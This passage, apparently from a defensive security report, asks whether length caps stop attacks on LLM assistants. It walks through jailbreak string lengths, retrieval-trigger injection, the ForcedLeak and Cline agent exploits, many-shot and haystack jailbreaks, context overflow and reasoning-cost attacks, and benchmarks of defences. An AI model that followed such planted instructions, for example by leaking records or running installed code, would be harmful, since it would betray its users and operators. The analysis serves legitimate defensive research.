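Automated jailbreaks add a string to a harmful request and adjust the string until the model complies. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) gives lengths of 20 tokens for GCG strings, about 60 for AutoDAN and about 480 for SAA. The paper's own method needs fewer than ten. Across 300 successful prompts, its additions averaged under three tokens on every model tested, and 2.3 on a small version of DeepSeek R1.

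The request itself adds to the attack's length. If it takes 20 tokens, the four methods need about 23, 40, 80 and 500 tokens in total. Halving the company's prompt limit to 250 tokens would stop SAA but not the other three. Stopping GCG would require a cap under 40 tokens, or about 160 characters of ordinary English.

Finding a short string that works can take many queries. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, about 256,000 queries, to optimise its 20 tokens, and they describe such methods as slow and less effective than skilled people. But the attacker does this work before submitting anything, and a cap on the finished string doesn't add to it.

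Attacks in plain language can also be short, including the invented scenarios that Salesforce and Check Point hope to block with length limits. Nasr and colleagues print one that their software wrote to attack a model with a protective system prompt. It sets the request in a spy thriller and is about 85 words (530 characters) long, roughly a quarter of what the company's prompt box accepts. The method that produced it succeeded in 98% of cases against that defence.

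### One fragment to get retrieved, another to do harm

Text planted in a document has more to do than text typed into a prompt. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest built around an email assistant, a planted email had to get itself retrieved, evade the defences and make the assistant call a tool. Chang and colleagues separate the first of these jobs from the rest. They split the injected text into a trigger fragment x, which exists only to get the text retrieved, and an attack fragment D, which carries the instructions. For an expected question q and an embedding model E, the attacker looks for the x of at most n tokens that maximises

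sim(E(q), E(x ‖ D)),

where x ‖ D means x followed by D. The search draws thousands of random fragments, scores them through the embedding model's public interface, and draws the next batch to resemble the best ones.

On seven of the 11 collections, triggers of 5 to 10 tokens gave near-perfect retrieval. Harder collections such as MS MARCO took around 15 tokens to reach 80% or more. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the quality of the competing documents did. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. The minimum length for an attack on a question is therefore higher when the store has many good answers to that question than when it has gaps.

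Repeating the expected question at the start of the planted text takes more tokens than using a short trigger. In a test with planted misinformation, a two-token trigger matched the 58% success rate that earlier work had reached by repeating questions of about nine tokens.

The attack fragment takes up most of the length. In their main retrieval tests, Chang and colleagues used a 60-word fragment, or about 80 tokens, that orders the model to answer "Yes" to everything. With a ten-token trigger, the whole text is about 90 tokens long, less than a fifth of one chunk in the company assistant. It would fit twice into the 200-token chunks of Google's example settings. Many embedding models combine information from all the tokens in a passage, so a long attack fragment probably also makes it harder for the trigger to get the text retrieved. The document attacker would then have a reason to be brief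 even where no cap exists.

Models did not always obey the text they retrieved. Chang and colleagues planted one email in a real corporate archive and asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ordinary questions about the mail. When several agents handled the question together, the email led them to run a program that copied the user's private login keys in 72% of runs with a ten-token trigger, and in 80% when the attacker also included the user's question. When a single agent had all the tools, the same kind of attack worked in only 2% to 4% of runs, although the system retrieved the email every time. Splitting the work among agents therefore made a far larger difference than adding tokens. The researchers suspect that the agent running the code trusted a request from another agent and never saw the email.

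### ForcedLeak: 42,000 characters, of which the attack used about 1%

In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with a company's customer records. The attack started from a Web-to-Lead form, a public form that potential customers use to send a company their details. Noma's researchers chose the form's description field because it accepted up to 42,000 characters, enough for complex, multi-step instructions.

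Anyone could submit the form. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to deal with the new lead. The agent read the record and followed the instructions in it to look up other leads' email addresses and include them in the web address of an image. Loading the image sent the data to whoever owned that address. Salesforce restricted the sites its pages could contact, but the registration of one permitted domain had lapsed, and the researchers bought it for $5.

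The payload Noma published is only a few hundred characters long, around 1% of the field's capacity. A 1,000-character cap would have reduced that capacity by 97.6% and still let the payload through. A 200-character cap might have stopped this version, but it would also have cut off customers who describe what they want in more than two or three sentences.

Salesforce fixed this by allowing its agents to send output only to web addresses on an enforced list of trusted ones, and by regaining control of the expired domain. These changes stop an instruction of any length from sending data to an outside server by this route, although it could still distort the agent's answers.

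### Cline: an attack in the title of a bug report

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations. Its developers work on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue" with a title and a description. On 21 December 2025, they added an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to give each new issue a first response. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, reports that their setup inserted the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt and that the agent was allowed to run commands on the machine it worked on.

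GitHub limits issue titles to 256 characters, and the researcher's sample title has about 200. It imitates an error message and tells the agent to install a helper tool before continuing with the issue. It identifies the tool by a shortened 8-character code. The full 40-character code would bring the title to about 230 characters, still within the limit. The harmful program is in the installed package, so the title limit doesn't apply to it, and it runs during installation, before the model can inspect it.

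The researcher tested this on a copy of the project, using their own account for the model, and the agent ran the command in every attempt. They then worked out what an attacker could do next, without attacking Cline itself. GitHub keeps a cache of files that a project's automated jobs share. An attacker could flood it with more than 10 GB of junk to push out the genuine files, plant altered ones, and wait for the nightly job that publishes a test version of Cline. That job held credentials that could also publish the version ordinary users install.

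The researcher reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day.

The evidence that a 200-character title was enough comes from the researcher's demonstration, because it is uncertain how the later, real attack began. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that suggested somebody had tampered with the cache. The researcher calls the issue agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm it. When Cline replaced its credentials after the disclosure, it deleted the wrong one, and on 17 February somebody used the one still active to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. The only change was that it also installed another program, OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

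The demonstration is more striking because Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant of the 13 models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, where 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded. Participants in the competition, though, also had to hide the attack from the user, and their text reached the agent in outside material such as tool results and files. Cline's program instead put the title in the same prompt as the developers' own instructions, which probably made it look more like a legitimate order. If so, where the program put the text mattered more than how long it was.

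### How low a cap would have to be

The comparison below converts the length of each attack in this section to tokens, assuming about four characters or three-quarters of a word per token. The figures for Cline and ForcedLeak are rough because web addresses and codes take more tokens than ordinary words.

| Attack | What it achieved | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, first eight challenges on ChatGPT | Printed a phrase or revealed a key | 7–24 tokens |
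| GCG string with a 20-token request | Made the model answer a harmful request | 40 tokens |
| Cline issue title | Ran the researcher's program | 50–80 tokens |
| Chang and colleagues, trigger and attack fragment | Got retrieved and forced a fixed answer | 90 tokens |
| ForcedLeak form entry | Sent out customers' email addresses | 100 tokens or somewhat more |
| Spy-thriller jailbreak | Made the model answer a harmful request | 130 tokens |
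| HackAPrompt, ninth challenge | Printed a phrase through a garbling filter | 227 tokens |

All of these attacks fit in the company assistant's prompt box. To exclude the Cline title and everything longer, the company would have to cut the limit to about 50 tokens, or 200 characters, which is roughly two sentences. The two shortest attacks in the table would still fit.

An attacker who puts the payload in a document has to fit it into a chunk instead of the prompt box. Chunks of 50 tokens would split most of these payloads, but they would also split the travel policy. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for injections in long documents, uses single-sentence payloads, many of which would fit in a 50-token chunk.

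### Are short payloads cruder or easier to detect?

A tight cap might still force attackers to use payloads that fail more often or are easier to detect. Some evidence suggests that shorter prompts fail more often. In *Red Teaming the Mind of the Machine* (2025), prompts of 101 to 150 tokens succeeded most often, at 80.3%, and longer prompts did slightly worse. If shorter prompts are weaker, a 100-token cap would lower attackers' success rate. But the comparison is between different prompts, so it can't show how shortening a particular attack affects its success.

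*Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) uses arithmetic problems and their worked steps to make DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, stop reasoning partway through. After software compressed the prompts by about half, the attack still worked in 65% of cases. The paper links success more to the logic the tokens express than to their number. This is consistent with HackAPrompt, whose winners cut their prompt from 950 tokens to 227 by keeping only the essential words.

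Heavily trimmed prompts seem to be fragile. The second-placed team in HackAPrompt found that an added space, a different quotation mark or a synonym could change the output. Schulhoff and colleagues identified at least 6,000 prompts in their data that worked only some of the time. This hardly matters to a prompt attacker, who can try again, but it is a greater problem for a document attacker, who may not know which model will read the text or what will surround it. A document attacker can test the payload on a similar system first, as the researcher in the Cline case did, and can use some of the space left under the cap to make it more reliable.

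The second half of the reply, that short payloads are easier to detect, has less support. One common check measures perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. For n tokens it is

exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ),

the exponential of the average surprise per token. Machine-made strings often look like gibberish and score high, but because the measure is an average, a very short string hardly moves it. Suppose a 20-token request has an average surprise of 3, which gives a perplexity of about 20. Adding 20 odd tokens with a surprise of 10 each raises the perplexity to about 665, which any filter would notice. Adding only two raises it to about 38, which is well within the range of clumsy but honest writing. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* makes the same claim for its own short strings, that they are harder for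 filters based on perplexity or length to catch.

Chang and colleagues found one case where a cap could support this kind of filter. Their planted text had a higher perplexity than genuine documents, and they got past the filter by repeating the text, which made it easier to predict but also longer. But a 500-token chunk has room for five copies of a 90-token payload, so the cap would again have to be very low to interfere.

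Filters that look for suspicious wording also have less text to examine when the payload is short. The Cline title contained only an error message and a request to install something, both normal in a bug report. It had no strange characters and no demand to ignore earlier instructions. Nasr and colleagues included several commercial and open-source detectors in their 29 scenarios, and participants got past them under a scoring rule that favoured short text.

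Shortening an attack may mainly make it harder to hide. Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it met the criteria for the agent's final reply, which normally included giving the user no sign of the attack. Instructions to hide the attack take extra words, so under a cap close to the minimum payload length, the attacker might have to omit them, and the user would be more likely to notice. No published experiment seems to have measured this effect, and it would begin only at caps of a few dozen tokens, far below the company assistant's 500-token prompt box and below the length of many honest questions.

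## Attacks that need long inputs

Some attacks fail when they are short. A cap on the text an attacker controls can weaken them, even if the cap is well above the length of a legitimate question. The best-known example is many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic and outside researchers described in April 2024. Over the previous year or so, the largest context windows had grown from about 4,000 tokens to a million or more.

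### Many-shot jailbreaking

The attacker writes a fake dialogue in which an assistant answers many forbidden questions, and ends it with the question they want answered. This exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Users rely on the same ability when they show a model ten product descriptions in the house style and ask for another.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on five models, including Claude 2.0 and GPT-4. On four kinds of harmful request, the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts tested, which had about 70,000 tokens. Part of the team separately tested the attack on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 examples, it succeeded against Claude 2.0 in 31% of cases,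 compared with 2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. All of these models are now obsolete, but the way success grew with the number of examples can be used to estimate the effect of a cap.

The growth followed a power law. For n examples,

−E[log P(harmful reply)] = C × n^(−α) + K.

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply, and E is the average over many requests. The left side is large when the reply is unlikely and falls to zero as the reply becomes certain. C sets how hard the attack is with one example, α sets how quickly further examples help, and K is the remainder that adding examples cannot remove.

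Anil and colleagues offer a simplified model of why this happens, in which one component of the network averages what it picks up from each example. Each example contributes the common pattern of answering whatever the user asks, plus something peculiar to that example. In an average of n examples, the peculiar parts shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which gives α = ½. If the examples are identical, they have no peculiar parts to average away, and α = 1. The researchers left it to later work to check whether real models contain such a component.

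We can illustrate a cap's effect with α = ½, K = 0 and an invented value of 8 for C. P is then exp(−8/√n), which is roughly the attack's chance of success when the harmful reply is a single word. If the 70,000-token prompts were the ones with 256 examples, each example took about 273 tokens.

| Cap in tokens | Examples that fit | Chance with C = 8 | Chance with C = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 256 | 61% | 37% |
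| 17,500 | 64 | 37% | 14% |
| 4,375 | 16 | 14% | 2% |
| 1,094 | 4 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 273 | 1 | 0.03% | under 0.0001% |

With C = 8, lowering the cap from 70,000 tokens to 4,375 cuts the chance of success from 61% to 14%, but an attacker who can make five independent attempts still has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The company assistant's prompt box holds about 500 tokens, enough for only one example of this length, so the cap works very well there.

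A length limit works less well when the examples are short. In another test, Anil and colleagues tried to make Claude 2.0 insult people who asked harmless questions, and about 8 examples worked more than half the time. The examples they print have roughly 40 tokens each, so 8 take up about 320 tokens and fit in the company's prompt box. In a third test, with yes-or-no questions about personality, around 128 examples made every model answer like a psychopath. One of the models, Llama 2, could take in only 4,096 tokens, so those examples can't have averaged more than 32 tokens each.

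### Why a cap and safety training work better together

The last column of the table represents a model with more safety training. Anil and colleagues tried both standard harmlessness training and training specifically to resist many-shot prompts. Both raised C and left α almost unchanged. When α = ½, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples for the same result. Without a length limit, the attacker can supply them, so training only makes the attack longer. Under a cap, the longer prompt may not fit, and the researchers accept that such training might suffice for models with a bounded context.

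They object that an attacker can lower C again by adding a second jailbreak. One that pressed the model to begin its answer with a compliant phrase raised the success rate at every length they tested. Adding machine-generated GCG strings raised it greatly when the prompt had no examples, but much less in long prompts, perhaps because such strings depend on their exact position. In the HarmBench test, combining methods raised the success rate from 31% to around 40%. An operator who sets a cap from measurements of the plain attack would therefore set it too high.

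*Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of its research, calls a shorter context window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely. But Anthropic wanted users to keep the benefits of long inputs, so it turned to classifying and modifying prompts before they reach the model. In one version, the system added about 70 words of warnings, split before and after the user's text. Against prompts with 205 examples, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Opening the prompt with sample refusals instead reduced it only to 54%. The researchers hadn't yet measured how the warnings affected answers to harmless questions.

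The prompt attacker normally controls the input length here. Anil and colleagues note that the plain attack requires API access, since chat apps don't let users insert fake turns. This requirement may not be much of an obstacle, because the attack still worked, and even seemed to improve, when they replaced the usual speaker labels with "Question" and "Answer".

Someone who can upload files and type prompts could put the examples in a document. The company assistant would split a 70,000-token file into 140 chunks and retrieve at most five, which hold about nine examples. A product that inserts small files whole would pass all 256 to the model. In such a product, a file-size cap limits how many examples reach the model, as retrieval does in the company assistant.

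### Is it the examples or the length?

In the original experiments, prompts with more examples were also longer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated number from length in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* by filling the same 128,000-token window with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful questions, with five random orderings of the examples. Success depended mainly on total length, so an attacker could not expect to get around a cap just by writing shorter examples.

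The researchers then varied the content, trying harmless questions and answers, ordinary prose, one example repeated hundreds of times, and meaningless Latin placeholder text. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked as well as harmful ones or better. A filter that looks for harmful examples would miss these prompts, but a length limit applies to them all.

In most of these tests, however, the long text mainly strengthened an existing jailbreak, because the prompt opened with an instruction designed to make the model misbehave. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted, except near the maximum length.

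The relation between length and success was also uneven. With the hostile instruction and question-and-answer examples, most models had a first weak point at 512 to 1,024 tokens. They then became more resistant, and weakened again near the maximum. An attacker can use any length up to the cap, so the best success rate available under a cap of T tokens is

S(T) = max { s(L) : L ≤ T },

where s(L) is the success rate at length L. Lowering a cap never helps the attacker, but it may not hurt them either. A cut from 60,000 tokens to 2,000 leaves the first weak point available, and if that was the higher of the two within reach, the cut gains nothing. The company's prompt box ends almost exactly where this weak point begins.

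When the filler was prose, the first weak point came later for most models, at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The company assistant's prompts don't get that long, but a service that retrieves 16,000 tokens by default reaches that length without help from the attacker. Nobody seems to have tested whether retrieved text has the same effect as the filler.

Kim and colleagues could not explain the mechanism, but Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour before and after it was trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests offers a clue. Before this training, the model was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones, as in-context learning predicts. The training made it less vulnerable to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. It may have taught the model to recognise a suspicious pattern without teaching it to refuse reliably in long contexts.

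Anil and colleagues found that the content of the examples mattered. When they wanted deceptive answers, examples that all concerned discrimination failed, while examples from a broad range of other topics worked as well as examples of deception. Kim and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from varied topics and suspect that the data explains the difference. Their examples came from public collections that may have been in the models' training data, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new ones.

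### Harmless text around a harmful request

In November 2025, Shah, Wu and colleagues described an attack in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that surrounds a harmful request with long, harmless passages on the same topic. A small model can write these passages, and the attack contains no harmful examples. They tested 80 requests from HarmBench and counted a success only when the model's answer fulfilled the request. The many-shot column below comes from their own comparison.

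| Model | Without long text | With long harmless text | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

Out of 80 requests, the rise on Gemini is about five requests and the fall on Mistral about three, so either could be chance. The rise on Llama is far too large to be chance. Mistral refused less often as the text grew, but it also got worse at carrying out the requests it accepted.

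The position of the request made a large difference. In prompts with 20,000 tokens of filler, the attack worked best when the request came first. On Llama, success fell steadily as the request moved towards the end. Qwen refused least often when the request was in the middle, but it also gave the fewest harmful answers there, apparently because it lost track of what the prompt had asked. A web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o was also easier to attack when the harmful goal came before the other material.

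Shah and colleagues suggest that applications put the user's question after any long documents. NVIDIA's book application puts the question before the retrieved sentence. Moving the question to the end adds no tokens and rejects no files, and it makes a prompt length limit more useful. The retrieved passages then come before the request, so an attacker who wants thousands of words of filler after it has to type them, and a 500-token box leaves little room for that.

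The topic of the filler also mattered. On Llama-3.1-8B, text from unrelated web-page code had much less effect than relevant passages. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that placeholder Latin worked on models of the same family. Their prompts opened with a hostile instruction, placed the question at the end and ran to 128,000 tokens, and any of these differences might explain the discrepancy. If relevance does matter, that is a problem for retrieval-augmented systems, because they are designed to fetch text on the topic of the question.

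### How long would an attacker make the filler?

Long prompts cost the attacker money, so Shah and colleagues calculated the best length for a fixed budget of B tokens. With a 100-token request and L tokens of filler, the attacker can afford

N = B / (100 + L)

attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. More filler raises p on susceptible models but lowers N.

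With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best length for the attacker was 1,000 tokens of filler per attempt, which allows about 9 attempts. With 50,000 tokens, the best length was 10,000 tokens of filler, which allows about 5. A 500-token prompt limit rules out both lengths, but the attacker can still make 20 attempts of 500 tokens each with the smaller budget, or 100 with the larger. The prompt limit makes this attack less efficient, but the system would also need to limit the number of attempts.

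### When one example works best

Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, found an attack that more text can weaken. It uses example sentences to turn a harmless word into a code name for a harmful one, and then makes the request with the code name. The researchers tried ten prompt lengths, from 1 example sentence to 28, on a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. A single sentence gave the highest score, 75%, compared with 28% for the direct request. (The score also rates how specific and convincing each answer is, so it isn't a simple count of successes.)

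Experiments on Google's Gemma 3 models suggest why. The smallest models did not understand the code name. Larger ones understood it after a single sentence, and further sentences made them more likely to notice the harmful meaning and refuse. The most effective length for the attack therefore varied by model.

The internal workings of a smaller Llama model fit this account. Its refusal mechanism seemed to act around layer 12 of 32, where the code word still had its ordinary meaning, and the harmful meaning appeared only in later layers. Yona and colleagues compare this to a program that checks a file, then opens it after someone has changed it.

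One sentence and a request might take 40 tokens, so no usable cap would stop this attack. A cap could even lead an attacker who began with 28 sentences to the version that works best. For commercial models, the researchers always used 50 sentences, and the attack scored 31% on GPT-4o and 16% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They didn't report whether fewer sentences would have done better, but an attacker can find out by trial. On the 70-billion-parameter model, taking the best result from all ten lengths raised the score to 90%.

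### Text that pushes out the operator's instructions

Long input can also remove instructions from the prompt. When a conversation outgrows the context window, a program that discards the oldest text may drop the system prompt first, even if the newer text is harmless. The overflow method in HackAPrompt instead kept the instructions in place and left the model almost no room to reply.

Suppose the company assistant has a system prompt of 500 tokens. In each turn, the employee types 500 tokens, the system retrieves 2,500, and the model replies with 300. If the program keeps everything in the history, the conversation grows by 3,300 tokens per turn. A 32,000-token window overflows in the tenth turn, and a million-token window in the 303rd.

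Cutting the prompt limit to 50 tokens would delay the first of these only to the twelfth turn, since most of the text comes from retrieval. The prompt attacker needs many turns more than long prompts. A document attacker can't force an overflow alone if the context budget is small, but in a product that inserts whole files, a single 75,000-token handbook immediately exceeds the 32,000-token window.

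A program can stop this attack at any input length by keeping the system prompt outside the text it may discard, or by rejecting requests that don't fit. A limit on the whole conversation also works, though users have to start again when they reach it. Microsoft restricted conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 for a related reason. Anil and colleagues cite that chatbot as an example of a model whose behaviour drifted in long conversations.

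By 2025, the largest providers had mostly switched to rejecting oversized requests. Starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's API returned an error instead of silently truncating the text as it had before. OpenAI's Responses API also returned an error by default, but developers could turn on automatic truncation, which dropped parts of the conversation. LM Studio offered a rolling window as one of several settings. These defaults may have changed since.

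Many applications also trim the history with their own code before they call the model, so checking the provider's default isn't enough. An operator can test for the problem by adding a harmless rule to the system prompt, such as ending every answer with a certain word, and continuing a conversation until it exceeds the context window. If the word disappears at that point, the program has probably discarded the rule, but if it disappears earlier, the model may have stopped following a rule that is still in the prompt.

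### Running up the operator's bill

A length cap has its most direct effect on cost. Providers usually charge one price per input token and a higher one per output token, and they count a model's hidden reasoning as output. For I input tokens, R reasoning tokens and A tokens of visible answer, a request costs

a × I + b × (R + A),

where a is the input price and b the output price. Prices vary between models and change often, so the table below assumes round figures of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An ordinary request to the company assistant has 3,500 input tokens, including the system prompt. Suppose the model uses 1,000 tokens to reason and 300 to answer.

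| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 3,500 | 1,300 | $0.03 |
| Million-token prompt, no cap | 1,000,000 | 1,300 | $3.02 |
| Ordinary question, 13 times the reasoning | 3,500 | 13,300 | $0.21 |
| Ordinary question, 46 times the reasoning | 3,500 | 46,300 | $0.71 |

Without a cap on prompt length, an attacker could spend $3,020 of the company's money with 1,000 requests. The cap reduces that to $30. The attacker can respond by sending 100,000 requests, which is much easier to notice than 1,000 but would still cost the company about as much as before. The company therefore also needs a quota for each user.

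When an operator runs its own model, long inputs use its processor time and memory. In a standard model, the work of self-attention roughly quadruples when the input doubles in length, so capping an input at half its length cuts that work by about three quarters.

File-size caps likewise limit the cost of indexing each file. If the embedding model costs $0.10 per million tokens, indexing a 10 MB text file costs $0.25, and indexing a 1 MB file costs $0.025.

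### Short text that makes a model think for longer

The last two rows of the table show extra computation that an input cap does not limit. In *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and Naseh, 2025), the attacker plants a harmless-looking puzzle in content that a reasoning model will read. The model works on the puzzle as well as the user's question, and still answers the question correctly. The attack increased the number of reasoning tokens 13-fold on FreshQA, which asks about current facts, 46-fold on SQuAD, which asks about short passages from Wikipedia, and 12-fold on MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning.

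In the company assistant, one planted chunk could multiply the model's reasoning on every question that retrieves it. If staff ask 10,000 such questions a month, 46 times the reasoning would raise the monthly bill from $300 to $7,050. At 100 tokens a second, an answer that took 13 seconds would take nearly eight minutes. Cutting the prompt limit from 2,000 characters to 200 would save about a seventh of a cent per question.

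This attacker controls the length of the model's output by writing a document, which does not have to be long. Users may notice the delay, but the answer gives them no reason to suspect the document. Safety filters tend to miss the puzzles because each one looks harmless. Kumar and colleagues examined several defences and concluded that the attack is hard to defend against. They also found that newer reasoning models could use up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens as earlier ones, at a higher price per token.

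*CODE* (2026) criticises earlier attacks of this kind for leaving out the link between retrieval and reasoning. Its own attack poisons the document store of a retrieval-augmented system and uses contradictions to make the model reason for longer. The poisoned documents could be hard to filter out because legitimate collections also contain contradictions. For example, a company that keeps both last year's travel policy and this year's may store two different hotel allowances.

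A limit on output tokens caps the cost directly. With a maximum of 8,000, no request in the example could cost more than about $0.13. But the model may reach the limit before it has written an answer, in which case the company pays for the reasoning and the employee gets nothing. The limit also cuts off honest questions that need a lot of reasoning, so the operator has to base it on the questions staff actually ask.

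## Why defences weaken as documents get longer

An attacker can place a short payload in an otherwise harmless document supplied by someone else, and the length of this host document may make a defence less effective. If it reliably does, a limit on document length would give some protection even though every payload fits within it. Researchers test this by keeping the payload fixed, lengthening the host document and counting how often the attack succeeds.

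### LongPIBench: four tasks with long documents

Most earlier benchmarks for prompt injection use inputs of tens to a few hundred tokens. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. In its four tasks, a model reviews a scientific paper, screens a CV, reviews a code change, or summarises an email thread and drafts a reply. GPT-5 wrote 100 documents for each task, section by section. The researchers repeated the tests on real documents, including 100 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected.

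The attacker's goal depends on the task: a rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 for the paper, "qualified" for the CV, approval of the code, or a link chosen by the attacker in the email summary. The researchers wrote six attacks by hand and produced two more with GCG. The simplest is a one-sentence request for the result. The strongest, authority spoofing, is written as if it came from someone in charge, such as the conference's organisers. Its version for papers is about 130 words, or 175 tokens, and would fill about a third of a chunk in the company assistant.

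On an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, the single sentence worked on every paper and CV, but on only 34% of code changes and 21% of email threads. Authority spoofing raised those two figures to 87% and 70%. Without an attack, the model approved 13% of the code changes. Newer models are still vulnerable. Averaged over the four tasks, authority spoofing produced the attacker's intended result in 61% of cases on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 8% and 10% without an attack.

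The researchers then tested six defences against authority spoofing. Three change only the prompt, by adding a warning, putting delimiters around the document, or repeating the task after it (the "sandwich"). SecInfer uses extra computation when the model answers. PromptLocate uses the DataSentinel detector to flag a document, then finds and deletes the planted passage. MetaSecAlign 8B is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained further to ignore instructions in documents. The table gives the attack success rate on the synthetic documents.

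| Defence | Papers | CVs | Emails | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Warning | 100% | 100% | 98% | 93% |
| Delimiters | 100% | 100% | 90% | 93% |
| Sandwich | 100% | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| SecInfer | 100% | 100% | 83% | 79% |
| PromptLocate | 56% | 32% | 45% | 47% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 100% | 100% | 40% | 71% |

The top row's figures for emails and code, 97% and 94%, are doubtful. Elsewhere the paper reports 70% and 87% for the same model and attack, and the figures in the table match its results for a different model, Qwen3-8B. If the lower figures are right, PromptLocate and MetaSecAlign prevented fewer of the email and code attacks than the table suggests.

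PromptLocate's failures on papers seem to come from the second of its two steps. DataSentinel flagged every paper, with or without an attack, so PromptLocate had the chance to find every planted passage, but the attack still worked on 56% of the attacked papers. On the real CVs, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with MetaSecAlign, compared with 42% with no defence.

### The same paper at three lengths

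SecInfer, PromptLocate and MetaSecAlign kept attack success at 0% or 1% on three older benchmarks with short inputs. The new results are much worse, but the tasks and the wording of the attack changed along with the input length. To isolate the effect of length, Liu and colleagues kept the paper, attack and model the same and gave the model either the abstract alone, the abstract with two randomly chosen sections, or the full paper.

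| Defence | Abstract | Abstract and two sections | "Full paper" | Full paper, from the previous table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Warning | 93% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Delimiters | 91% | 91% | 96% | 100% |
| Sandwich | 90% | 93% | 96% | 100% |
| SecInfer | 92% | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| PromptLocate | 13% | 19% | 45% | 56% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 0% | 2% | 78% | 100% |

The column that the paper labels "full paper" is flawed because all seven of its figures equal the averages over the four tasks, which include CVs, emails and code, while the two columns to its left cover papers only. If the last column, which covers papers alone, is used instead, MetaSecAlign goes from 0% to 2% to 100%, and PromptLocate from 13% to 19% to 56%. The figures still rise, but more steeply, though the last column comes from a separate test whose instructions to the model differed slightly.

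The differences between the abstract and the two extra sections are small enough to be chance, since each figure comes from only about 100 papers. Nearly all of the loss therefore happened between a few sections and a full paper, and the researchers tested no length in between.

SecInfer did well on the older benchmarks but failed on 92% of abstracts in the new test. Abstracts are short, so document length can't explain the difference. Something else about the new test, perhaps the appeal to authority, was enough to defeat it.

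For the company assistant, the length of the exposed text matters, not the size of the original file. Its five chunks total 2,500 tokens, which is probably closer to an abstract with two sections than to a full paper of 10,000 tokens or more. If MetaSecAlign behaved the same way on these chunks, it would mostly work. A product that inserts whole files might insert a 75,000-token handbook, which is several times longer than the papers on which MetaSecAlign failed every time. The operator of such a product would have to test the defence at the longest input the product accepts.

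### MINE: short and long versions of the same question

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, made a closer comparison for question answering. They started with questions about short passages and had GPT-5.4-mini add text before and after the sentence containing the answer, without repeating the answer. This produced 694 pairs of short and long contexts. Short contexts in this kind of test usually have 100 to 300 words, and the long ones average 4,032 words, or 4,927 tokens. The planted text told the model to do something unrelated, such as write an advertisement. The table gives success rates averaged over five attacks, first for short contexts and then for long ones.

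| Defence | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% → 87% | 70% → 76% | 76% → 73% |
| Reminder before the text | 90% → 85% | 43% → 81% | 71% → 71% |
| Warning | 86% → 87% | 51% → 80% | 65% → 59% |
| Spotlight (marks the text as data) | 74% → 62% | 57% → 58% | 61% → 52% |
| Sandwich | 62% → 52% | 29% → 25% | 33% → 28% |
| RAGDefender (groups similar passages) | 83% → 87% | 52% → 81% | 69% → 66% |
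| MELON (runs the model a second time) | 46% → 21% | 14% → 11% | 16% → 12% |
| INDIRECT-PIA (trained filter) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| MINE | 0.5% → 1.6% | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0.5% → 0.7% |

Without a defence, length made little difference. Three defences became much weaker in long contexts on Llama-3.1-70B but changed by only a few points on the other models. The sandwich defence and MELON worked somewhat better in long contexts on all three models. A low attack success rate can also be misleading, because a defence can stop an attack by removing the evidence too. INDIRECT-PIA blocked every attack, but when the planted text imitated a natural change of topic, Llama-3.1-70B answered only 4% of the short-context questions and 20% of the long-context ones correctly.

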